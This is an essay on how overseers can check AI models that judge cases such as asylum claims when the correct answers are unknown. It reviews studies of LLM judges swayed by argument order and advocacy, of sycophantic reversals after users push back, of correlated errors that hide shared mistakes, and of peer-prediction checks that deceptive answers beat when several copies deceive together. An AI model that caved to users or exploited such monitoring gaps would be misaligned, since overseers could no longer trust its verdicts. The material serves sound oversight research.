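Everyone agrees that the order of two answers shouldn't decide between them, but whether sympathy for a party should affect the verdict is more controversial. In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which American federal judges decided an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers varied how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The portrayal had a large effect on the judges' decisions, while precedent had no detectable effect. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character.

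In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded in the same way. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, with little success.

The comparison has weaknesses. Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each of the four versions. The original study also appeared years before GPT-4o, so the model's training data may have included discussion of it. Liu's altered cases avoid this problem.

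Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes how the same two researchers then replicated a different experiment, in which 61 federal judges had decided which of two states' laws applied to a car accident that injured a passenger. The experiment varied whether a firm rule or a flexible standard governed the choice, where the accident happened, and how sympathetic each party was. GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome in 100% of cases, and the judges in 52%.

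Guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time. Given the small sample, the judges' true rate of correct answers could be anywhere from about 40% to 65%, so the experiment doesn't show that they did better than chance. But the researchers counted any departure from the law as an error, and they acknowledge that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows. Judges also rarely do this kind of technical exercise without help from their clerks.

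Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, members of the public and legal professionals, including judges, decide cases in which law and justice conflict. The six experiments used short invented cases and produced about 50,000 decisions. The human participants balanced the legal rules against the justice of the outcome. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents changed little. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would do, but remained far more rigid than people.

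A Washington Post column quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* remarks that the judges' response to "legally irrelevant" factors shows either their fallibility or their superior wisdom. The case for wisdom is that general rules fit some situations badly, and experienced judges notice when they do. Posner leans this way. In a lecture the school reported, he noted that law students apply rules as rigidly as the models do and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He suggests that the models are rigid because they learn from written opinions, which give the official story of how judges decide and omit their real motives.

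The case against sympathy is that judges tend to feel it for people who resemble them or tell their story well. A judge who helps a likeable defendant is in effect treating an unlikeable one more harshly for the same conduct. If judges never mention sympathy in their opinions, nobody can appeal against it.

Part of this disagreement goes away if the overseer separates liking someone from noticing that a rule would have a harsh result. Whether the asylum applicant is charming has no bearing on whether militiamen threatened her or would harm her if she returned. But some countries let officials grant permission to stay on humanitarian grounds, and in those decisions her illness or her children's schooling is legally relevant. The overseer therefore needs a separate list of irrelevant factors for each question the model answers. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that the wording of the instructions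 matters a great deal, because a model told simply to apply the law may ignore hardship even where the law lets officials consider it.

### The argument or the advocate

A hearing is useful only if the judge is open to persuasion, but a party shouldn't win just because its lawyer is more skilful. Suttle and Lillis measured how much advocates' skill influenced LLM judges in their 15 split appeals from three jurisdictions.

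Each of the four AI advocates wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, 1,200 arguments in all. The researchers repeatedly drew a case at random, along with an argument for each side by different advocates, and gave the same material to all 20 judges. Since each advocate was equally likely to get either side, a judge who paid no attention to advocacy would let every advocate win about half the time. If two advocates meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of those trials, the judge's persuadability is

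|m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

The score is 0 if the advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. An advocate who wins 75 trials out of 100 gives a score of 0.25. The judges' average scores across all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the better advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive advocate and GPT-4o the least.

A low score can mean that a judge forms its own view of the case. It can also mean that the judge can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. To find out which, the researchers reversed the order of the two arguments in some trials. Separately, they had each judge decide the cases without any arguments, and then decide them again after reading only GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result. The table shows six of the judges. (Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last two columns.)

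| Judge | Better advocate wins | Result changed when order was reversed | Decision changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 16% | 76% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano changed its decision 82% of the time when it read only one side, and reversing the arguments changed its results more often than a coin toss would have, even though it looks the hardest to persuade in the first column. The first three judges seem to have resisted advocacy because they had views of their own.

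One-sided arguments were especially effective on Claude models that could see their own earlier answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials when it read the opposing argument in a fresh conversation, but in 55% when the same argument came as a user's reply to its first decision. GPT-5.1's rate fell slightly, from 17% to 11%. Since the argument was the same in both settings, the increase for Claude probably reflects a tendency to give way to the user. An official who argues with a model about an asylum file could get a different verdict because of this tendency alone.

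The effect of order differed between judges in direction as well as size. A judge whose result changes when the arguments swap places has chosen the same position, first or second, both times. The published rates imply that GPT-5-nano chose the first position twice in about 30% of trials and the second twice in about 28%, so neither position had much advantage. Mistral Small, another of the judges, chose the first position twice in about 3% of trials and the second twice in about 32%, so whoever spoke last had a large advantage.

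Suttle and Lillis conclude that changing the order of the arguments affected almost every model's results more than ordinary instability would. Their evidence is weaker than it could be because they didn't rerun the same arguments in the same order. Instead, they compared how often reordering changed the result with how often each model gave its usual answer to a case without any arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree up to 15% of the time, and its 11% rate of changed results may just be rerun noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree at most 6% of the time, which makes its 18% rate of changed results much harder to attribute to chance.

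### Content and style

Suttle and Lillis ran two tests of whether advocates won through their legal points or through better writing. In the first, they gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made, which should help them win if judges respond to legal content. In eight contests, an advocate with the summary faced the same model without it. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight, taking 51% to 68% of trials, although only one result was statistically significant by itself. The weaker advocate, GPT-4o, gained more than GPT-5.1 did, as one would expect if it had been missing good points.

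The second test compared jurisdictions. Models are probably more accurate on American law than Irish law, so they should be better at recognising a strong legal argument in an American case. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the judges were more persuadable in the American cases. This fits the idea that content matters, but there were only five cases from each jurisdiction, so the difference could also come from the particular disputes. Neither test shows how much of the advocates' success came from style.

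Human readers don't provide a clear benchmark either. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than the 90 expected from guessing. Like the LLM judges, both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, but unlike them, neither rated GPT-4o lowest. The LLM judges may be responding to something that lawyers don't value, but the graduates agreed so little that their ratings are a poor measure of what lawyers value. Also, nobody tested how persuadable human judges are by giving them the same pairs of opposing arguments that the LLM judges received.

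Some judges responded to the number of arguments. When one side made more separate points than the other, one version of Qwen3-8B ruled for that side 59% of the time, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro did so only 43% of the time. Submissions that relied mainly on the text of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. But the choice of argument, like the order of the parole hearings, was not random. Suttle and Lillis point out that advocates may appeal to purpose when they have nothing stronger, so a weak case could explain both the choice of argument and the loss.

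They argue that how persuadable a judge should be is partly a political question about how the justice system should treat people who can't argue well for themselves. This matters for asylum because many applicants have no lawyer. An overseer could set a limit in advance, such as requiring that rewriting an applicant's statement in better prose not raise the grant rate by more than two percentage points.

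### Changes that should matter

A model that ignores the whole file will pass every test for irrelevant factors, so the overseer also needs to change factors that should affect the verdict. The war crimes experiment varied both precedent, which was supposed to matter, and sympathy, which was not. If it had varied only sympathy, GPT-4o would have got the same result as a model that never read the briefs.

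The two kinds of change should be as similar as possible in length and position. Suppose the asylum applicant says in her interview that she stayed indoors at her cousin's house for five weeks. In one copy, the overseer changes the cousin to an aunt throughout the file. In another, the applicant says that she went to work every day during those weeks, which makes it less likely that she was in hiding. Lawyers agree beforehand that only the second change is relevant and that it counts against her. Three invented models then grant the claim at these rates:

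| | Original file | Cousin becomes aunt | Applicant went to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 59% | 42% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model C | 60% | 43% | 42% |

Model A responds as it should. Model C reacts about as strongly to a trivial edit as to a damaging one. Model B may not have processed the sentence, or it may have had enough other evidence for its verdict, so the overseer should try several relevant changes before calling it insensitive.

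The lawyers can say only which way the grant rate should move, and that a more damaging change should lower it at least as much as a milder one. Without ground truth, the overseer can't say that the rate should have fallen by exactly 18 points.

The same pairing would help test whether an advocate's skill sways a judge. The overseer could take a clumsy argument for the applicant and have two new versions made. An editor improves the prose in one without adding any points, while a lawyer adds a good legal point to the other in equally clumsy prose. A judge that responds to arguments rather than skill should move toward the applicant only after reading the lawyer's version.

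## What agreement among several judges shows

An overseer can give the same asylum files to several models, or to a model and an official, and compare the verdicts. Suppose two judges decide 100 files and differ on 30. As with Fischman's two Miami judges, if every file has a right answer, one judge is wrong each time the two differ. The 200 verdicts therefore include at least 30 errors, so the judges' average accuracy is at most 85%.

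The judges' true average accuracy may be much lower, because a file that both get wrong adds two errors and no disagreement. If they made the same mistake on 20 of the 70 files where they agreed, their average accuracy is 65%. If they agree on all 100 files, the comparison sets no limit on their accuracy, since both could be right every time or wrong every time.

### Alarms that need no answers

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into a general method. The overseer sets a standard and counts each judge's verdicts. A program then checks every possible tally of right answers to see whether all the judges could have met the standard. If no tally allows this, at least one judge has failed to meet the standard.

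For example, the overseer might require each model to be right about at least 70% of the claims that deserve asylum and at least 70% of those that don't. Out of 100 files, Model A grants 60 and Model B grants 20. Model B can be right about at most 20 deserving claims, so it can meet the standard only if 28 or fewer claims are deserving. Model A refuses 40 claims, so it can meet the standard only if 57 or fewer are undeserving. Those limits allow for at most 85 files, but there are 100, so at least one model fails the standard.

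Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 comparisons of chatbot answers from a benchmark, graded by GPT-4 and by the benchmark's creators. The creators preferred the first answer five times and the second ten times, and called ten ties. GPT-4's counts were 4, 18 and 3. The paper reports that these counts would trigger an alarm at any required accuracy above 46%, but this appears to be a miscalculation. If the first answer was better in six comparisons and the second in 15, with four ties, both graders could have judged at least two-thirds of each kind correctly. The alarm should therefore sound only when the required accuracy is above two-thirds.

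Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that the alarm has no false positives as long as right answers exist. However, it can't show which judge is at fault, and counting totals can miss a conflict, because two models that each grant 50 of 100 claims might disagree on every one. A fuller version therefore compares verdicts claim by claim. An overseer who doubts an official answer key can enter it as one more judge. But no version can detect when judges agree on a wrong answer.

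### Estimating accuracy from agreement

To estimate the judges' accuracy, rather than just put bounds on it, an overseer has to assume something about their errors. Overseers usually assume the errors are independent, meaning that on cases with the same right answer, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. Let c be twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. If judges 1 and 2 make independent errors and agree on a share A of the cases, then

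2A − 1 = c₁ × c₂

Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32 and c₂c₃ = 0.24, where each c is twice that judge's accuracy minus 1. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. Judges 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time. The same equations fit judges who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the overseer must also assume that the judges do better than chance.

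In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a more general method for grading doctors without knowing the correct diagnoses. It gives each rater a separate error rate for each kind of case, so it can describe an official who refuses too readily but is usually right when granting. The calculation can start by treating the majority verdicts as correct and estimating each rater's error rates from them. It then uses those rates to weight the votes and get new probable answers, re-estimates the rates from those answers, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

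Consensus theory also estimates raters' competence from their answers and gives more weight to the more competent raters. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* (1997) applied it to elbow X-rays. The model assumes that raters are as good at recognising a problem as at recognising its absence. In 1,200 simulated datasets, its estimates seemed robust even when raters didn't meet that assumption. The researchers also compared its estimates for the X-rays with follow-up data and concluded that the model was accurate when the raters were highly competent.

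Breaking the independence assumption can cause much larger errors in the estimates. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are copies of one model, always give the same verdict and are right 70% of the time. Judge 3 is independent and right 90% of the time. The copies agree with each other on every case and with judge 3 on 66%. The equations then give an accuracy of 100% for the copies and 66% for judge 3, which ranks the most accurate judge last.

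### Scoring a report by what it reveals about others

Peer prediction scores a written report by how much it helps to predict someone else's report on the same case:

score = ln(chance of the other report, given this one) − ln(chance of the other report)

Suppose two readers assess the asylum file separately, and the second writes that the cousin needed five weeks to raise money. Without either report, a language model gives that remark a 5% chance. If giving the model the first report raises the chance to 20%, the first reader scores ln 4, or about 1.4, for that remark. An auditor can calculate this score without knowing whether the remark is true. A bland report that would suit any file leaves the chance at 5% and scores zero, while a misleading report can lower the chance and score below zero.

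This kind of score should be hard to inflate with better prose. A mathematical result called the data-processing inequality implies that rewriting a report without going back to the file can't, on average, increase the information it shares with an independent report. In practice a language model only estimates the probabilities used in the score, so researchers have to test whether better prose can still raise it.

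Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, tested peer prediction on peer reviews. For about 180 student reviews, its scores correlated at 0.43 with an instructor's grades, or 0.48 when only information beyond the abstract of the reviewed work earned credit. GPT-4o's direct grades correlated slightly better, at 0.54, but were easier to manipulate. On reviews of 300 conference papers, adding meaningless sentences raised GPT-4o's scores but not the peer-prediction scores. GPT-4o also scored fake reviews written from the abstract alone above real human ones, while peer prediction scored the fake ones lower. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, found the same trade-off across peer review, summarisation and question answering. LLM judges matched human ratings best,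 but scores based on shared information were harder to manipulate.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used peer prediction to detect deceptive answers. A small "expert" model predicted one model's answer with and without seeing another's. The method worked best when the expert was much weaker than the models it was scoring, probably because a weak expert depends more on the answer it is shown. The correlation between average scores and accuracy varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This variation is a reason for caution about using the scores to support credibility findings.

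Peer prediction also has trouble with shared errors. In one of Qiu and colleagues' set-ups, which used four copies of a model, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two copies were deceptive. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, GPT-4o might unfairly get the top score. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a partial remedy in which a language model generates answers and workers get credit only for agreement that those answers don't explain. This works only if the generated answers capture what the cheating workers' models have in common.

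### Different models, same mistakes

Using models from several companies doesn't make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

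*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models and showed that it distorts grading, because a judge that shares a mistake will mark it as correct. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

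In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much a panel loses this way. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority,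 at 70.7%.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions on which the 100 people disagreed. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges on a separate test with definite answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors on the sentence task more similar.

Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Strong models shared few errors with weaker open-weight ones (a correlation of 0.07), so adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the panel's effective size,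 from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

Models can make the same error because they follow the same convention. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry question on which four models all gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. Models judging asylum claims could likewise all have learned the same mistake about delay from written refusals.

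### Why agreement loses more than disagreement

Suppose two judges are each right in 80% of yes-or-no cases. The table compares independent errors with errors as correlated as those of the three strong models.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 73% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 13% |
| They disagree | 32% | 14% |
| Chance that an agreed verdict is right | 94% | 85% |

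Agreement raises the chance that a verdict is right from 80% to 94% if the judges' errors are independent, but only to 85% if the errors are correlated. A disagreement still proves that one judge is wrong, however correlated their errors are. But correlation makes disagreements rarer, so they reveal only 52% of the cases containing an error, compared with 89% when errors are independent.

An overseer can therefore send every disagreement to a person, but needs to know how correlated the judges' errors are before trusting their agreement. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring this correlation on a small set of cases with trusted answers. For asylum files, the overseer could run the insertion test on two models and count how often both miss the same planted item. If each model misses 10% of the items and their errors are independent, both will miss the same item about 1% of the time. If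 both miss the same item 6% of the time, their errors have a correlation of about 0.56. This test would reveal items that both models overlook, but not a mistake about delay that both make.

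## Whether the checks predict accuracy where answers are known

Process checks are meant for cases without known answers, but researchers can test them on cases where the answers are known. They give several judges the same task, score each judge on a check without using the answers, and see whether the judges with better scores are also more accurate. If the people or models that contradict themselves least are also right most often about sums or elections, an overseer has some reason to prefer a coherent judge for asylum claims, where the answers are unknown.

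Applying the result to a new field assumes that passing the check is about as closely related to accuracy there as in the field where it was tested. This assumption fails if judges make a different mix of mistakes in the new field. Suppose the noise in Judge A's estimates has a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in Judge B's has a standard deviation of 3. If neither judge is biased, their mean squared errors are 1 and 9, and a check that repeats cases correctly ranks A higher. If A also has a bias of 5, its mean squared error is 26, but the check still ranks A higher because repeating cases doesn't reveal a constant bias. Nobody can test the assumption directly on asylum files, because the correct answers are unknown. A check that has worked in several fields, including some where judges share misconceptions, is more likely to work in a new one than a check that has worked only on arithmetic.

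### Mental arithmetic and golf

In 2009 Weiss and colleagues tested the CWS index on two tasks with known answers. A judge scores higher on this index by telling different cases apart and giving the same verdict when a case is repeated. In the first task, 20 students added or multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads. Each problem stayed on the screen for three to five seconds, too briefly for most students to work it out properly. Each operation had 64 problems at each of three levels of difficulty, and the students saw every problem twice. In the second task, 12 experienced golfers each putted 42 times at a taped cross 1.2 to 1.5 metres away.

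The researchers ranked the participants by average error and by the index, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. The golf result is striking because the index used only how far each ball rolled, not where the target was or even which starting points were farther away.

Because the samples are so small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.75 for arithmetic, and from about 0.15 to 0.9 for golf.

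Consensus predicted golfers' accuracy better than the index did. Golfers whose putts rolled about as far as the group's average were usually the accurate ones, with a correlation of 0.89. One would expect this when everyone aims at the same visible target and misses it in different ways. But if adjudicators all wrongly distrust delay, a consensus score would reward those who share the mistake.

The researchers also tested whether each student's answers followed the pattern of addition or multiplication, regardless of accuracy. Most students' answers did, so this check couldn't separate good calculators from poor ones.

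### Forecasts

Paleka and colleagues ran a larger test with AI forecasters built on eight language models. They scored each forecaster on ten consistency checks and compared the results with its Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). For each check, most forecasters answered 200 sets of related questions from prediction markets and similar sites, and 300 from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The two figures in a cell come from two ways of measuring violations.

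| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A, times chance of B given A, equals chance of both | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.69 |
| Paraphrases get the same chance | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

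The checks probably differ in how well they predict accuracy partly because some are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies the paraphrase and negation rules. It fails the conditional rule because it gives 50% for "A and B" when its answers for "A" and "B given A" imply 25%.

More capable models do better on both the checks and the forecasts, which explains part of the correlation. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined checks had a stronger correlation than the exam on both sets, so they seem to measure something beyond general ability, although Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters.

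Later work suggests that the link weakens among strong models. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) compared LLM judges' consistency with their Elo scores, ratings based on people's votes between chatbot answers. The correlation was 0.91 across all the judges but only 0.12 within the strongest group. The groups were small, so the 0.12 is imprecise. Simple checks may also have become too easy to distinguish between models. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did extremely well at ordering related outcomes correctly and at giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to a sensible total.

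Ranking judges is also easier than picking out which of one judge's verdicts are wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) had four AI agents repeat tasks and counted the different sequences of actions each took on a task. Agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on tasks where they took at most two different sequences, and 41% to 65% where they took four or more. Much of this gap came from task difficulty, since agents are both steadier and more accurate on easy tasks. On the hardest tasks, three of the four agents were wrong more often when they were steadier.

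Shared misconceptions are a similar problem. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. These questions are a closer parallel than golf for an overseer worried about the belief that frightened people flee at once.

### Making forecasts consistent

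Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster to fit chosen consistency rules, but its accuracy did not reliably improve. So even if consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, forcing a forecaster to be consistent may not make it more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They asked GPT-5.1, with web search, 1,587 questions about future events. Another model wrote related questions for each one, such as its opposite or a stricter version. The researchers then tried several ways of reconciling the answers. The table shows how each method changed the Brier score on the original questions (lower is better) and two kinds of violation.

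| Method | Brier score | Totals that should be 100% | Stricter event given a higher chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the answers to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make them consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of each question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Train a small model on outcomes and consistency, showing it the reasoning behind each answer | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
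| The same, without rewarding consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| The same as the fourth, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |

The two methods that removed every violation either barely improved accuracy or reduced it. Rewarding consistency during training had no detectable effect on accuracy, while removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. The gain seems to have come from reading the evidence behind several related forecasts together.

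The small gain from the nearest consistent set is compatible with the theorem that such a set always has a lower total error, because the theorem covers the whole group of related questions and Yuan and colleagues scored only the original ones. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest consistent answers are both 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the second answer improves and the first, which was right, gets worse.

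### Comparing a model with officials

Government agencies seldom have known answers to check their decisions against, but they sometimes have a later court ruling. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits, and veterans who lose can appeal to a court. For years the Board had staff lawyers review a random sample of draft decisions and ask judges to correct legal errors before issuing the decisions. In a 2019 study covering 2003 to 2016, Daniel Ho and three colleagues used the random selection to compare reviewed decisions with the rest. The review made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the Board. The researchers attributed this to the Board's own performance measure, because the Board wanted to report a high accuracy rate and finding more errors would have lowered that rate.

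The study tested whether the review improved decisions, which is not quite the same as testing whether passing the review predicted that a decision would be upheld in court. But it gives an overseer a reason to compare any in-house accuracy score with a measure the agency doesn't control. Engstrom and Ho (2020) cite the study in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* when they warn that agencies can game measures they define themselves.

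They propose "prospective benchmarking", in which an agency adopting an AI tool reserves a random set of cases for officials to decide in the ordinary way. Random selection matters because volunteers may differ from others in ways that affect the results. For example, the US Social Security Administration compared branches that chose to group similar cases together with branches that refused, but the branches that volunteered may have had keener managers. Reserved cases also show whether a tool is getting worse as applicants or their lawyers change, and they keep officials practised at deciding cases themselves.

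Engstrom and Ho point out that the officials may not provide a fair comparison. People who have worked with a tool may learn to look only for the faults it flags and so agree with it too often. Officials who fear for their jobs might also work unusually hard on the reserved cases, while those who like the tool might try to match it. Using staff who learned the work before the tool arrived, and having teams decide cases together, would reduce these problems but not eliminate them.

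Even with perfect procedures, officials' decisions aren't ground truth. If an asylum model disagrees with officials on 15% of reserved files, and the officials are wrong on 20%, the model could be wrong on anywhere from 5% to 35%. The comparison shows how the model would change outcomes, and for which applicants, but not whether the changes would be improvements.

Even a model that is more accurate than people can look poor when graded against their answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), five people guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. Their answers contained no logical contradictions, but only 60% were right, against about 80% for the best-performing models. If the models' errors were independent of the people's, an overseer who graded those models against the people's answers would have given them a score of about 56%.

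Statistical refinements don't solve this problem. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses AI judgments to choose which items people label, favouring those on which human answers are hard to predict. It corrects for the uneven selection by giving more weight to labelled items that were unlikely to be chosen. In one test, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, against about 1,100 for its best rival. But it estimates the average human label. In asylum cases, an overseer could use it to estimate how often officials would grant claims, but not how often they should.

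### Searching for truth by its consistency

The students and golfers didn't know about the CWS index and were simply trying to be accurate. But a model trained to pass a check is rewarded for passing, even if its judgments are inaccurate. The clearest evidence of what can go wrong comes from attempts to find the truth inside a model using consistency alone.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to recover what a model "knows" even when its answers are false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No". It records the numbers inside the model as the model reads each version, and subtracts the average for each kind of answer so that the words "Yes" and "No" matter less. It then fits a simple formula, called a probe, that turns those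 numbers into a probability that the version is true. With p₁ for the "Yes" version and p₂ for the "No" version, the probe is trained to minimise

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises answering 50% both times, which would also make the first term zero. The formula doesn't use the correct answers. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth satisfies these rules and that few other features inside a model would. Across ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on correct answers.

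Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy the rules without detecting truth. A probe could instead detect any feature that a question either has or lacks, such as the word "banana". It could set p₁ to 1 and p₂ to 0 when the question has the feature, and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller would always be 0, so the penalty would be zero and the probe would score as well as one that detects truth.

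The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so the researchers checked whether training produces them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts. Many of the probes learned to detect which word had been added, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt reported what someone called Alice thought of the film, and the probes learned her opinion. An asylum model might contain a feature for what an official would probably conclude. That feature would be just as consistent as the truth about the militiamen, and might be easier to find.

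### Training on coherence

Wen and colleagues got much better results by asking for more than logical consistency. Their method searches for a set of labels that a model finds coherent, then trains the model on them. Each set gets the score

α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time, repairs contradictions and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score.

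Coherence training used no correct answers but was nearly as accurate as training on them. It scored 77.0% at checking maths solutions and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% for training on correct answers. Wen and colleagues also used coherence training to build an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which did as well on average as one trained with human labels, though worse at maths and coding. Coherence training can therefore improve accuracy, including on questions about misconceptions.

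The contradiction count mainly stopped the search from giving every item the same label, which makes labels very easy to predict. Most of the success depended on what the model had already learned. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: preferring coherent answers guards against fitting noise, and works best when the original model is already a good approximation of the data. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, their method did no better than guessing, because the model had learned no connection between a poem's quality and the sun.

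In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test data make such methods look too good. They tested contrast-consistent search and several related methods, including a relative of Wen's that needs less compute, on harder material. When prompts for maths problems said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident on contested political claims as on maths.

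The researchers could see these failures because they had the answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that in a field without answers, a method can fail without anyone noticing. Asylum files contain many features that a method could pick up instead of the truth, such as the country of origin or the tone of an earlier caseworker's note.

### Which checks to keep out of training

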